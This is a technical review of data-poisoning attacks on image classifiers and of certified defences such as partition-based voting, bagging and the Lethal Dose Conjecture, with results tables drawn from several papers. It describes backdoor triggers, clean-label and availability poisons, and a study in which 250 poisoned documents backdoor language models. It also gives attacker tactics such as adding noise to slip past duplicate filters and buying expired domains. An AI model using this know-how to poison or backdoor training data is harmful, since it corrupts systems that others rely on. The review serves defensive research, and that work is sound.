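The exact figures are uncertain. Standard errors are mostly between 4 and 7 percentage points, and the paper's baseline test of convex polytope, also with 5 poisoned images among 500, gives 88% instead of 100%. When Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same transfer-learning set-up for every attack, convex polytope again did worse on large datasets, succeeding 33% of the time with 2,500 images and 4% with 50,000. Feature collision's success rate varied between 10% and 23% over the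 same range, with no clear trend, and neither backdoor attack exceeded 10%.

### Fewer images can also mean less training

Zhao and Lao (2020), in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, tested an attack on a network that already classified CIFAR-10 with 18.95% error. Their poison aims to make the network call everything an airplane. They take images of other classes, strengthen the features that the network associates with the true class, weaken those it associates with airplanes, and label the results "airplane". They then retrain the network on a small set that mixes these images with clean ones. These are the test errors after retraining, in percent:

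| Share poisoned | 100 images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.97 | 23.84 | 36.38 |
| 30% | 19.64 | 54.49 | 49.53 |
| 50% | 22.27 | 70.15 | 55.42 |

Zhao and Lao conclude in their main text that the attack is particularly effective with smaller training sets. Their appendix supports this only for the reduction from 1,000 images to 500, and only when at least 30% of the images are poisoned. With 100 images, the attack barely works. A variant that makes the network misclassify only trucks weakened at each reduction. When half the images were poisoned, it lowered accuracy on trucks by 51 percentage points with 1,000 images, 24 with 500 and 5 with 100.

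The smallest set may look safe because the network hardly trained on it. Zhao and Lao's main experiment used 20 passes through the data in batches of 128 images. If they used the same settings for every set, the network was updated 20 times on 100 images and 160 times on 1,000, all at a very low learning rate. A network that barely changes keeps its original accuracy but also learns little from the clean images.

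At a fixed poisoning rate and number of passes, a network trained on fewer images also sees poisoned images fewer times, which complicates comparisons of dataset sizes. If 1% of the images are poisoned, 100 passes through 50,000 images expose the network to poisoned images 50,000 times, while 100 passes through 5,000 images do so only 5,000 times. Increasing the number of passes through the smaller dataset to 1,000 restores the 50,000 exposures, but the network then sees each poisoned image ten times as often. An experiment on dataset size should therefore report results both with the same number of passes and with the same number of updates.

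### Keeping the poison and losing clean images

Schwarzschild and colleagues also raised the number of poisoned images while keeping the dataset at 2,500. Combining those results with their 1% experiment shows what happens when the number of poisoned images stays fixed and the clean images become fewer. Both used the same transfer-learning set-up. These are the success rates, in percent, when the victim has the same network as the surrogate:

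| Poisoned images | Full dataset at a 1% rate | Feature collision, full dataset | Feature collision, 2,500 images | Convex polytope, full dataset | Convex polytope, 2,500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 | 10 | 23 | 19 | 24 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 23 | 59 | 19 | 38 |
| 250 | 25,000 | 14 | 93 | 2 | 49 |

In the last row, feature collision succeeds more than six times as often on the dataset with 22,500 fewer clean images. For this attack, the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned images. At a rate of 1%, the attack succeeded in 22% of trials with 25 poisoned images among 2,500, and no more often with 250 among 25,000.

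Carlini and Terzis found nearly the opposite for backdoors in image-caption models. They added a 16-by-16-pixel patch to some photographs and gave them captions that mentioned the attacker's label. They kept the number of poisoned images fixed and varied the size of the dataset. With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor was about equally strong at every size from 50,000 to 3 million, although the poisoning rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned images, it stayed strong up to a million images and weakened at 2 and 3 million.

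To save computation, this experiment measured attack success only indirectly, by how much more similar the model rated two images containing the trigger than two ordinary images. This measure is informative because, in an earlier test, the model was much more likely to give two images the same label when it rated them as more similar. But the results don't show how often the attack would have succeeded at each size.

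The two attacks may differ because clean images counteract feature collision more than they counteract the backdoor, though neither paper tests this explanation. A feature-collision poison is meant to move one photograph across the boundary between two classes, and clean images of both classes help hold that boundary in place. Few clean photographs contain the backdoor's patch, so adding more of them provides little evidence against the false association. If each image is also used a fixed number of times during training, adding clean images doesn't change how often the network is trained on the patch.

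Even in image-caption models, the number of poisoned images doesn't always predict whether an attack succeeds. Three poisoned images in a collection of 3 million succeeded in 40% of trials, while 15 in a collection of 15 million succeeded in 20%. These results don't support Carlini and Terzis's statement that the larger collection wasn't much harder to poison. The collections also differed in content, so size may not be the only cause of the difference.

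Repeating the same poisoned image may not strengthen an attack either. In one of Zhao and Lao's tests, a network reached 54.8% error when retrained on a single poisoned image, but 41.1% when retrained on 100 or 500 copies of it. They conclude that an effective set of poisoned images needs variety, so having more poisoned files doesn't necessarily make an attack stronger.

### What newer studies add

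Recent vision studies often change the number of poisoned examples and the poisoning rate together. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which poisons the captions of image-caption models, reports that attack success rises quickly once there are enough poisoned examples and then levels off. For attacks on a single image, it levels off at 35 examples. The paper presents this as evidence that the number matters. But adding poisoned examples to a dataset of fixed size also raises the rate, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

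The amount of poison required also depends on the trigger. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) poisoned 2% of CIFAR-10 (1,000 images) for WaNet and BppAttack but 0.3% (150 images) for other attacks, because networks have difficulty learning those two faint triggers at low rates. Its clean-label attacks were limited to lower rates on datasets with many classes, because such attacks can alter only images of the target class, which make up just 1% of CIFAR-100.

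A higher poisoning rate may not always help the attacker. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses a simple model mathematically and finds that raising the rate can strengthen the model's response to a weak trigger but reduce its response to a strong one. If deep networks behave the same way, removing clean images, which raises the rate, would sometimes weaken a backdoor with a strong trigger. The model is much simpler than an image classifier, so deep networks may behave differently.

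The clearest recent evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters comes from language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on far more clean text. The attack failed with 100 documents. This resembles the result with 300 and 75 poisoned images, but text models learn from different data, so their thresholds may differ.

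### A theoretical limit

In theory, shrinking a dataset at random should not help even the best possible defence. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, consider the most data-efficient method for learning a task. If this method needs $n$ clean examples to classify a particular test image correctly, they conjecture that the number of poisoned examples any defence can tolerate in a training set of size $N$ is at most proportional to

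$$\frac{N}{n}$$

If a learner needs about $n$ clean examples and one in every $n$ training examples is poisoned, a random sample of $n$ will contain one poisoned example on average, so the learner can't count on getting a clean sample of that size.

Keeping a random tenth of the data divides both the number of poisoned images and the number that training can tolerate by ten, so the trainer gains nothing on average. Removing only clean images lowers the tolerable number and leaves the poison in place. A method that can learn from fewer examples raises the tolerable number, which is one reason to consider voting among models trained on separate small subsets.

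Wang, Levine and Feizi prove the relationship for a few simplified tasks, including one in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points, but it remains a conjecture for real images. The relationship also assumes a powerful attacker, who knows how the clean data are distributed and can delete training examples as well as add them. The limit applies to the best possible defence, so it is consistent with attacks that succeed against ordinary training using only a few poisoned images.

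The conjecture concerns attacks on one known test image. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) cautions that extending it to availability poisons, which aim to lower overall accuracy, may overestimate their effect. The attacker has to use the same poisoned images against every test image, and images that work against one may not work against another.

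### When most images are poisoned

Availability poisons lose most of their effect when even a small share of the images is clean. Liu and colleagues poisoned random portions of CIFAR-10 and trained on the mixture without a defence. These are some of the clean accuracies, in percent, where a model trained only on clean images reached 94.68%:

| Poison | 20% poisoned | 60% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
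| Error-minimising | 93.63 | 91.07 | 86.63 | 79.57 | 21.05 |
| Robust error-minimising | 94.56 | 94.43 | 94.19 | 81.39 | 25.44 |
| Targeted adversarial | 93.94 | 91.27 | 88.42 | 85.98 | 8.17 |
| Synthetic separable | 94.42 | 91.38 | 88.07 | 82.26 | 19.07 |

Liu and colleagues say that poisoning 80% of the data lowers accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average. But in their full table, accuracy at that level averages 89.0% across the eleven poisons, which is less than 6 points below the clean model. The average drop reaches about 11 points when 90% of the data is poisoned.

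Much of this accuracy comes from the remaining clean images. In the earlier experiment by Huang and colleagues, training on the 10,000 clean images alone gave almost the same accuracy as training on the full mixture. Training on a random subset would therefore lower accuracy, because a tenth of a 50,000-image dataset that is 80% poisoned would contain only 1,000 clean images and 4,000 poisoned ones.

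Clean images in the training set also make JPEG compression less useful. With 80% of the data poisoned, JPEG at quality 10 lowered accuracy under all eleven poisons, from 89.0% to 84.0% on average, and with 90% poisoned it raised accuracy under only four. Liu and colleagues nonetheless describe their defence as effective against every poison in this test. Greyscale conversion worked better against some poisons. With 80% of the data poisoned, it raised accuracy under the error-minimising poison from 86.63% to 90.96%.

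These results apply when the poisoned images are spread evenly over the classes. When Liu and colleagues instead poisoned every image of cars, which is also 10% of CIFAR-10, accuracy on cars fell to 0.10% with the error-minimising poison and to zero with the targeted adversarial one. When they spread the same amount of either poison at random, overall accuracy was about 94%. With the autoregressive poison, however, accuracy on cars was 97.70% even when every car image was poisoned.

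### Choosing which images to keep

A selection rule helps if it discards a larger share of the poisoned images than of the clean ones. If the original poisoning rate is $r$, and the rule keeps a fraction $a$ of the clean images and $b$ of the poisoned ones, the new rate is

$$r'=\frac{rb}{rb+(1-r)a}$$

Suppose 500 of 50,000 images are poisoned and a selection rule keeps 10% of the clean images. If it keeps half of the poisoned images, 250 remain among 5,200, and the poisoning rate rises from 1% to 4.8%. If it keeps 2% of the poisoned images, 10 remain among 4,960, and the rate falls to 0.2%. The two datasets are almost the same size, but the first has 25 times as many poisoned images.

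Selecting images by difficulty could weaken or strengthen a poison. Some selection methods keep the images on which a model has the highest loss, because easy images seem to add little. Such a method should discard many error-minimising poisons, whose perturbations make the label easy to predict. But it might keep the poisoned images of the clean-label backdoor attack, which are deliberately made hard to classify. Keeping the easiest images should have the opposite effect. The result also depends on when difficulty is measured, since an image with a trigger becomes easy once the network has learned the trigger.

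Removing duplicates is another common rule. The targeted attack on image-caption models repeats one photograph with different captions, so a filter for identical images would catch it. Carlini and Terzis point out that such filters are meant for ordinary errors, and that an attacker can get past them by adding a little random noise to each copy, which doesn't weaken the attack.

Limiting the number of images from each website would restrict the attacker's access to the training set rather than weaken the poison itself. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted the sources of the first 100 results. The most common source supplied between 5 and 14 images, depending on the class. A limit of three per source would therefore remove few images from most sources but restrict an attacker who controls only one. It would be less effective against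 an attacker who buys many expired domains.

Other selection rules are designed to find poisoned images. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to separate probably clean images from probably poisoned ones. A rule designed only to save computation may accidentally raise the poisoning rate, whereas this kind is meant to lower it. Its success depends on whether the detector recognises the particular trigger.

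Dataset distillation goes further and replaces the original images with a small set of synthetic ones. The trainer optimises the synthetic images until a network trained on them behaves much like one trained on the full dataset. This removes every original file, but not necessarily the poison's effect. If a poison strongly affects training, as an availability poison does when it covers the whole dataset, distillation may reproduce its effect because the synthetic images are optimised to match that training. A poison in only a few images might disappear because it contributes little to the average that the synthetic images have to match. A trainer who distils a suspect dataset should therefore test the resulting model as carefully as one trained on the original images.

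## Can training many models on small subsets guarantee protection?

Training many models, each on its own small subset, and having them vote can guarantee protection, but only when the attacker poisons a tiny share of the images. On CIFAR-10, the standard method guarantees correct answers for half of the test images if an attacker adds or removes up to nine of the 50,000 training images. Its overall accuracy is 70%. It provides no guarantee when the poison covers the whole dataset.

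### How the vote works

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA; Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into $k$ separate subsets. An image's subset number is the remainder when the sum of its pixel values is divided by $k$. DPA trains one model on each subset and predicts the class that gets the most votes.

Because each image's subset depends only on the image itself, adding or removing one image never moves another to a different subset. Levine and Feizi also sort the images in each subset and fix the random seed, so that identical subsets always produce identical models. Adding or removing one image can therefore change only one model, and so only one vote.

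In the worst case, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up and shrinks the lead by two. If the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the prediction withstands

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

changes, where $t$ is 0 if a tie would go to the winner and 1 if it would go to the runner-up. DPA settles ties in favour of the class that comes first in the list. With more than two classes, the guarantee is the smallest $r$ over all the rivals.

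Suppose a trainer splits 50,000 images into 250 subsets of about 200 and trains one model on each. For a given image, 140 models vote "cat", 80 vote "dog" and 30 vote for other classes. Adding or removing 30 training images could at most produce a tie of 110 to 110. The prediction therefore withstands 30 such changes, about 0.06% of the training set, if ties favour "cat", and 29 if they favour "dog". Altering an image counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the new version may go into a different subset, so the guarantee covers 15 or 14 altered images respectively.

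The guarantee doesn't limit how much an attacker can change each image, so poisoned images can look like anything and carry any label. An attacker could choose which subset an image goes into by slightly changing one pixel, but the guarantee still holds because it already assumes that every poisoned image flips the vote that helps the attacker most. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) nonetheless replaces the plain sum of pixel values used to assign images to subsets with a randomly weighted sum that is harder to manipulate.

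The guarantee also covers backdoors, in that poisoning doesn't change the vote on an image with a trigger. This doesn't help if the trigger also fools clean models, for example by hiding the object.

### How much it guarantees on CIFAR-10

A guaranteed prediction can still be wrong, so researchers count the test images for which the vote is both correct and guaranteed. The accuracies below come from Levine and Feizi. The guaranteed shares come from Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, who repeated the tests with 50 and 250 subsets and got almost the same accuracies. All results are percentages of test images:

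| Subsets | Images in each | Average single model | Vote | Correct and guaranteed: 10 changes | 20 changes | 50 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.39 | 70.16 | 46.44 | 19.36 | 0 |
| 250 | 200 | 35.17 | 55.65 | 44.31 | 34.01 | 13.55 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.20 | 44.52 | – | – | – |

More subsets allow larger guarantees, because a vote among $k$ models can never withstand more than $k/2$ changes. But more subsets also leave each model fewer images to learn from, so accuracy falls. With 250 subsets, the vote is correct and withstands 30 changes for only about a quarter of the test images, so the lead in the worked example is larger than usual.

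These accuracies are far below the roughly 95% that an ordinary ResNet-18 reaches on the full dataset. Levine and Feizi used an older network design, which may explain a small part of the gap.

The guarantee is much larger when the task is easy. With 1,200 subsets of 50 handwritten digits each, the vote was correct 95.85% of the time, and the guarantee covered 448 changes to the training data for half of the test images. Subsets of the same size gave 44.52% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On German road signs, 50 subsets gave 89.20% accuracy and a median guarantee of 20 changes, but with 100 subsets accuracy fell to 55.90% and the median guarantee to 4 changes.

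Results also improve if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and needs only the labels in its own subset. With 1,000 subsets of CIFAR-10, this version reached 89.02% accuracy, and its predictions for half of the test images withstood 392 changed labels. It assumes the images are trustworthy, so it offers no guarantee against altered pixels.

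All these figures somewhat understate the guaranteed overall accuracy, because they are calculated as if the attacker could choose a different set of poisoned images for every test image. Wang, Levine and Feizi found that, with 50 subsets, 67.85% of test images were individually guaranteed against a single change to the training data, but no such change could bring overall accuracy below 68.79%.

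### Overlapping subsets and better vote counts

Bagging is an older method that trains each model on a random sample of the data and combines the models' predictions by vote. The samples overlap, so one poisoned image can reach several models, but most small samples contain no poison if the poisoning rate is low enough. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) proves how many poisoned images the vote can withstand.

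Their guarantee depends on how often a model trained on a random sample would vote for each class. If the rates for the top two classes were exactly 56% and 32%, matching 140 and 80 votes out of 250, the guarantee would tolerate 53 inserted images when each sample contains 200 images, compared with at most 30 for DPA. But the trainer can't train a model on every possible sample, so the rates have to be estimated. With 1,000 models and 10,000 test images, allowing for estimation error reduces the 53 to about 15. Even then, there is up to a 0.1% chance that at least one of the 10,000 guarantees is wrong.

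Wang, Levine and Feizi compared published CIFAR-10 results and found that DPA guaranteed more than 46% of test images against 10 poisoned images, while bagging guaranteed less than 40%. This comparison favours DPA if the attacker alters existing images, because each altered image counts as one change under bagging but two under DPA. DPA's share against 10 altered images would therefore be the 34% in the table for 20 changes.

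Bagging has a similar trade-off between accuracy and protection. Larger samples make each model more accurate but are more likely to contain poison. Jia and colleagues got much larger guarantees on CIFAR-10 when their models used features from a network already trained on ImageNet, but they had to assume nobody had poisoned that network.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, replace the random sampling with a fixed rule that limits how many models are trained on any one image. They also calculate how many predictions a single set of poisoned images could change at once, rather than assuming that the attacker can choose a new set for each test image.

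Wang, Levine and Feizi's finite aggregation uses overlap in a more controlled way. It splits the data into $kd$ small parts and gives each part to $d$ of the $kd$ models, so each model still trains on about $1/k$ of the data. A poisoned image reaches $d$ models, which is the same share of the total as the one model it reaches in DPA.

The guarantee improves because the trainer can check how those $d$ models actually vote. Suppose a part goes to 32 models, of which 18 vote "cat", 10 vote "dog" and 4 vote for something else. If poison turns all 32 votes into "dog", "cat" loses 18 votes and "dog" gains 22, so the lead of "cat" over "dog" shrinks by 40. DPA would put the change at 64, because it assumes that all 32 models had voted "cat".

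The measured gain on CIFAR-10 was modest. With $k=50$ and $d=32$, the share of test images guaranteed against 10 changes rose from 46.44% to 50.31%, and accuracy on clean data stayed at about 70%. This required training 1,600 models instead of 50.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) instead changes how the votes are counted. After the first round, each model votes again, for whichever of the two leading classes it scored higher. In the worked example, the 30 models that had voted for other classes would choose between "cat" and "dog", which could widen the lead. Combined with a boosted version of DPA, the method improved on earlier guarantees by about 12% to 27%.

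### What it costs on a larger dataset

Wang and Feizi tested DPA on ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images. To save computation, they made each model's layers narrower as the number of models grew. These are some of their results:

| | One model | 3 models | 7 models | 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class (%) | 52.53 | 35.92 | 25.96 | 18.29 |
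| Correct class among top 100 (%) | 97.03 | 92.70 | 88.72 | 83.17 |
| Total training time (hours) | 5.3 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Time to classify 50,000 images (seconds) | 14.8 | 28.9 | 47.2 | 119.4 |

Training many models took less time than training the single model, so the number of models need not make training slow. Classifying images, however, took up to eight times as long. The main problem is that using sixteen models loses about two thirds of the original accuracy and guarantees protection against at most 8 changes, or 0.0006% of this dataset.

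Wang and Feizi suggest estimating the largest practical number of subsets by dividing the dataset's size by the number of images a model needs to reach the desired accuracy. When the vote was accurate at all, it was never much more accurate than its individual models, so a trainer can train one model on a small subset to estimate the vote's accuracy before training the rest.

Voting can also weaken attacks that are too large for the guarantee. Wang and Feizi placed a black patch in the centre of some training images and changed their labels to the attacker's class. They tried a patch of 16 by 16 pixels and one of a single pixel. These are the attack success rates, in percent:

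| Poisoned images | Large patch, one model | Large patch, 16 models | One pixel, one model | One pixel, 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 70.27 | 22.51 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 128 | 95.04 | 83.50 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 1,281 | 99.49 | 99.00 | 67.36 | 0.35 |
| 3,843 | 99.76 | 99.61 | 80.89 | 2.13 |

With 1,281 poisoned images, voting nearly eliminates the one-pixel backdoor but has almost no effect on the large patch. Wang and Feizi attribute the successes to what they call poisoning overfitting. Each of the 16 models trains on data with the same poisoning rate as the single model's but with only about 80 poisoned images, so it may memorise those images without learning the trigger.

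The explanation fits the clean-label backdoor that nearly disappeared on smaller CIFAR-10 subsets, but this experiment can't confirm it. The 16 models were narrower than the single one, and they had fewer updates because they made the same number of passes through less data. Success rates for the individual small models would have tested the explanation more directly. Wang and Feizi expect that attackers could design triggers that a model learns from few examples, and voting would then lose this advantage.

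### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The results on digits, road signs and photographs suggest that the guarantee depends on how many examples a model needs to learn. This fits the Lethal Dose Conjecture of Wang, Levine and Feizi, which proposes that the number of poisoned examples any defence can tolerate is at most proportional to $N/n$, where $N$ is the size of the training set and $n$ is the number of clean examples the most efficient learner needs.

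The supporting argument concerns two possible versions of a task that call for different answers but produce the same examples except for about one in 100. A learner needs on the order of 100 examples to tell which version it faces. An attacker who changes about 1% of the dataset can make one version look exactly like the other, so that no learner can tell them apart. When the informative examples are rarer, the learner needs more data and the attacker needs fewer changes.

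They prove the relationship for simplified tasks, two of which are extreme cases. In the easiest, the learner can already group images perfectly into $k$ classes and only has to learn each group's name. This takes about $k$ examples, and poisoning about $1/k$ of the data defeats any defence. In the hardest, the labels of $m$ different inputs are unrelated, so the learner has to memorise them. This takes about $m$ examples, and poisoning about $1/m$ of the data is enough to defeat any defence. Classifying real photographs falls somewhere between these extremes.

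DPA comes within a constant factor of this limit if its models learn as efficiently as possible. With subsets of $n$ images there are $N/n$ models, and if the winner leads by a share $\Delta$ of the votes, the guarantee is approximately

$$r\approx\frac{\Delta}{2}\cdot\frac{N}{n}$$

In the worked example, $\Delta$ is 60/250, or 0.24, and $N/n$ is 250, which again gives 30.

According to this formula, small subsets protect a prediction only when there are many of them. If the trainer throws away 90% of the data and keeps subsets of 200, there are 25 models instead of 250. With the same vote shares, 14 models vote "cat" and 8 vote "dog", and the prediction withstands at most 3 changes. Splitting the remaining 5,000 images into 250 subsets wouldn't restore the guarantee, because models trained on 20 images each would rarely agree on the right answer. Voting provides no guarantee for a single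 model trained on one small subset.

Models that can learn from fewer examples allow a stronger guarantee. Wang, Levine and Feizi trained DPA's models with stronger random augmentation, and on CIFAR-10 the models then needed only half as many images to reach the same accuracy. This allowed twice as many subsets, which roughly doubled the guarantee. On road signs, the guarantee more than tripled. They credit the augmentation, but they also trained these models for at least three times as many passes over the data and in smaller batches, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

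### Newer guarantees

Pretrained models need even fewer examples. *LeFCert*, the method in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025), uses a handful of labelled images to adapt models pretrained on images and text to a new task. On a benchmark of small CIFAR images, it reached a certified accuracy of 96% against three poisoned examples. The paper puts this 60% above DPA in relative terms, which implies about 60% certified accuracy for DPA. The guarantee covers only the adaptation step, so it doesn't protect against poison already in the pretrained model.

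Strong guarantees may not require so many subsets. DPA treats each model as a black box and assumes that one poisoned example can always flip its vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand. When the individual models were robust, a few large subsets gave stronger guarantees than many small ones. The calculation is exact only for sufficiently wide networks, and it covers changed labels but not yet altered pictures.

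Some methods don't use voting. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) offers exact guarantees for unmodified training, and *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) addresses backdoors.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) offers the guarantee closest to the case of most image poisons, which use faint perturbations, because it limits how far each poisoned image may change. In one test, researchers adapted a pretrained model to recognise a condition in retinal scans, using batches of 6,000 images. The guaranteed accuracy fell below that of the original model once an attacker could change about 500 images per batch by more than 0.02. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 5 brightness levels. The guarantee therefore covers changes to about 8% of images, a much larger share than DPA can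 cover, but the changes must be very small, and robust pretraining had already prepared the model for them.

### When every image is altered

Voting works because poison affects only a minority of the models. An availability poison that alters all 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 counts as up to 100,000 changes, while a vote among 250 models can withstand at most 125. Every subset contains only poisoned images, so all the models can learn the same false shortcut and make the same mistakes, in which case even a unanimous vote is no more reliable than a single model's prediction.

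Poisoning a small fraction of the dataset can affect most of the models. If 1% of the images are poisoned at random, the chance that a subset of 200 contains none is $0.99^{200}$, or 13%, so about 87% of the models train on at least one poisoned image. Many of them may still vote correctly, as the one-pixel backdoor showed, but the guarantee no longer applies.

Splitting the data could even make a partial availability poison more harmful. When the error-minimising poison is applied to 80% of CIFAR-10, a single model can still reach almost 87% accuracy by learning from the 10,000 clean images. A subset of 200 images would contain only about 40 clean ones. DPA's accuracy was 44.52% with 50 images per subset, all of them clean, so a vote among models trained on the poisoned subsets would probably be much less accurate than the single model.
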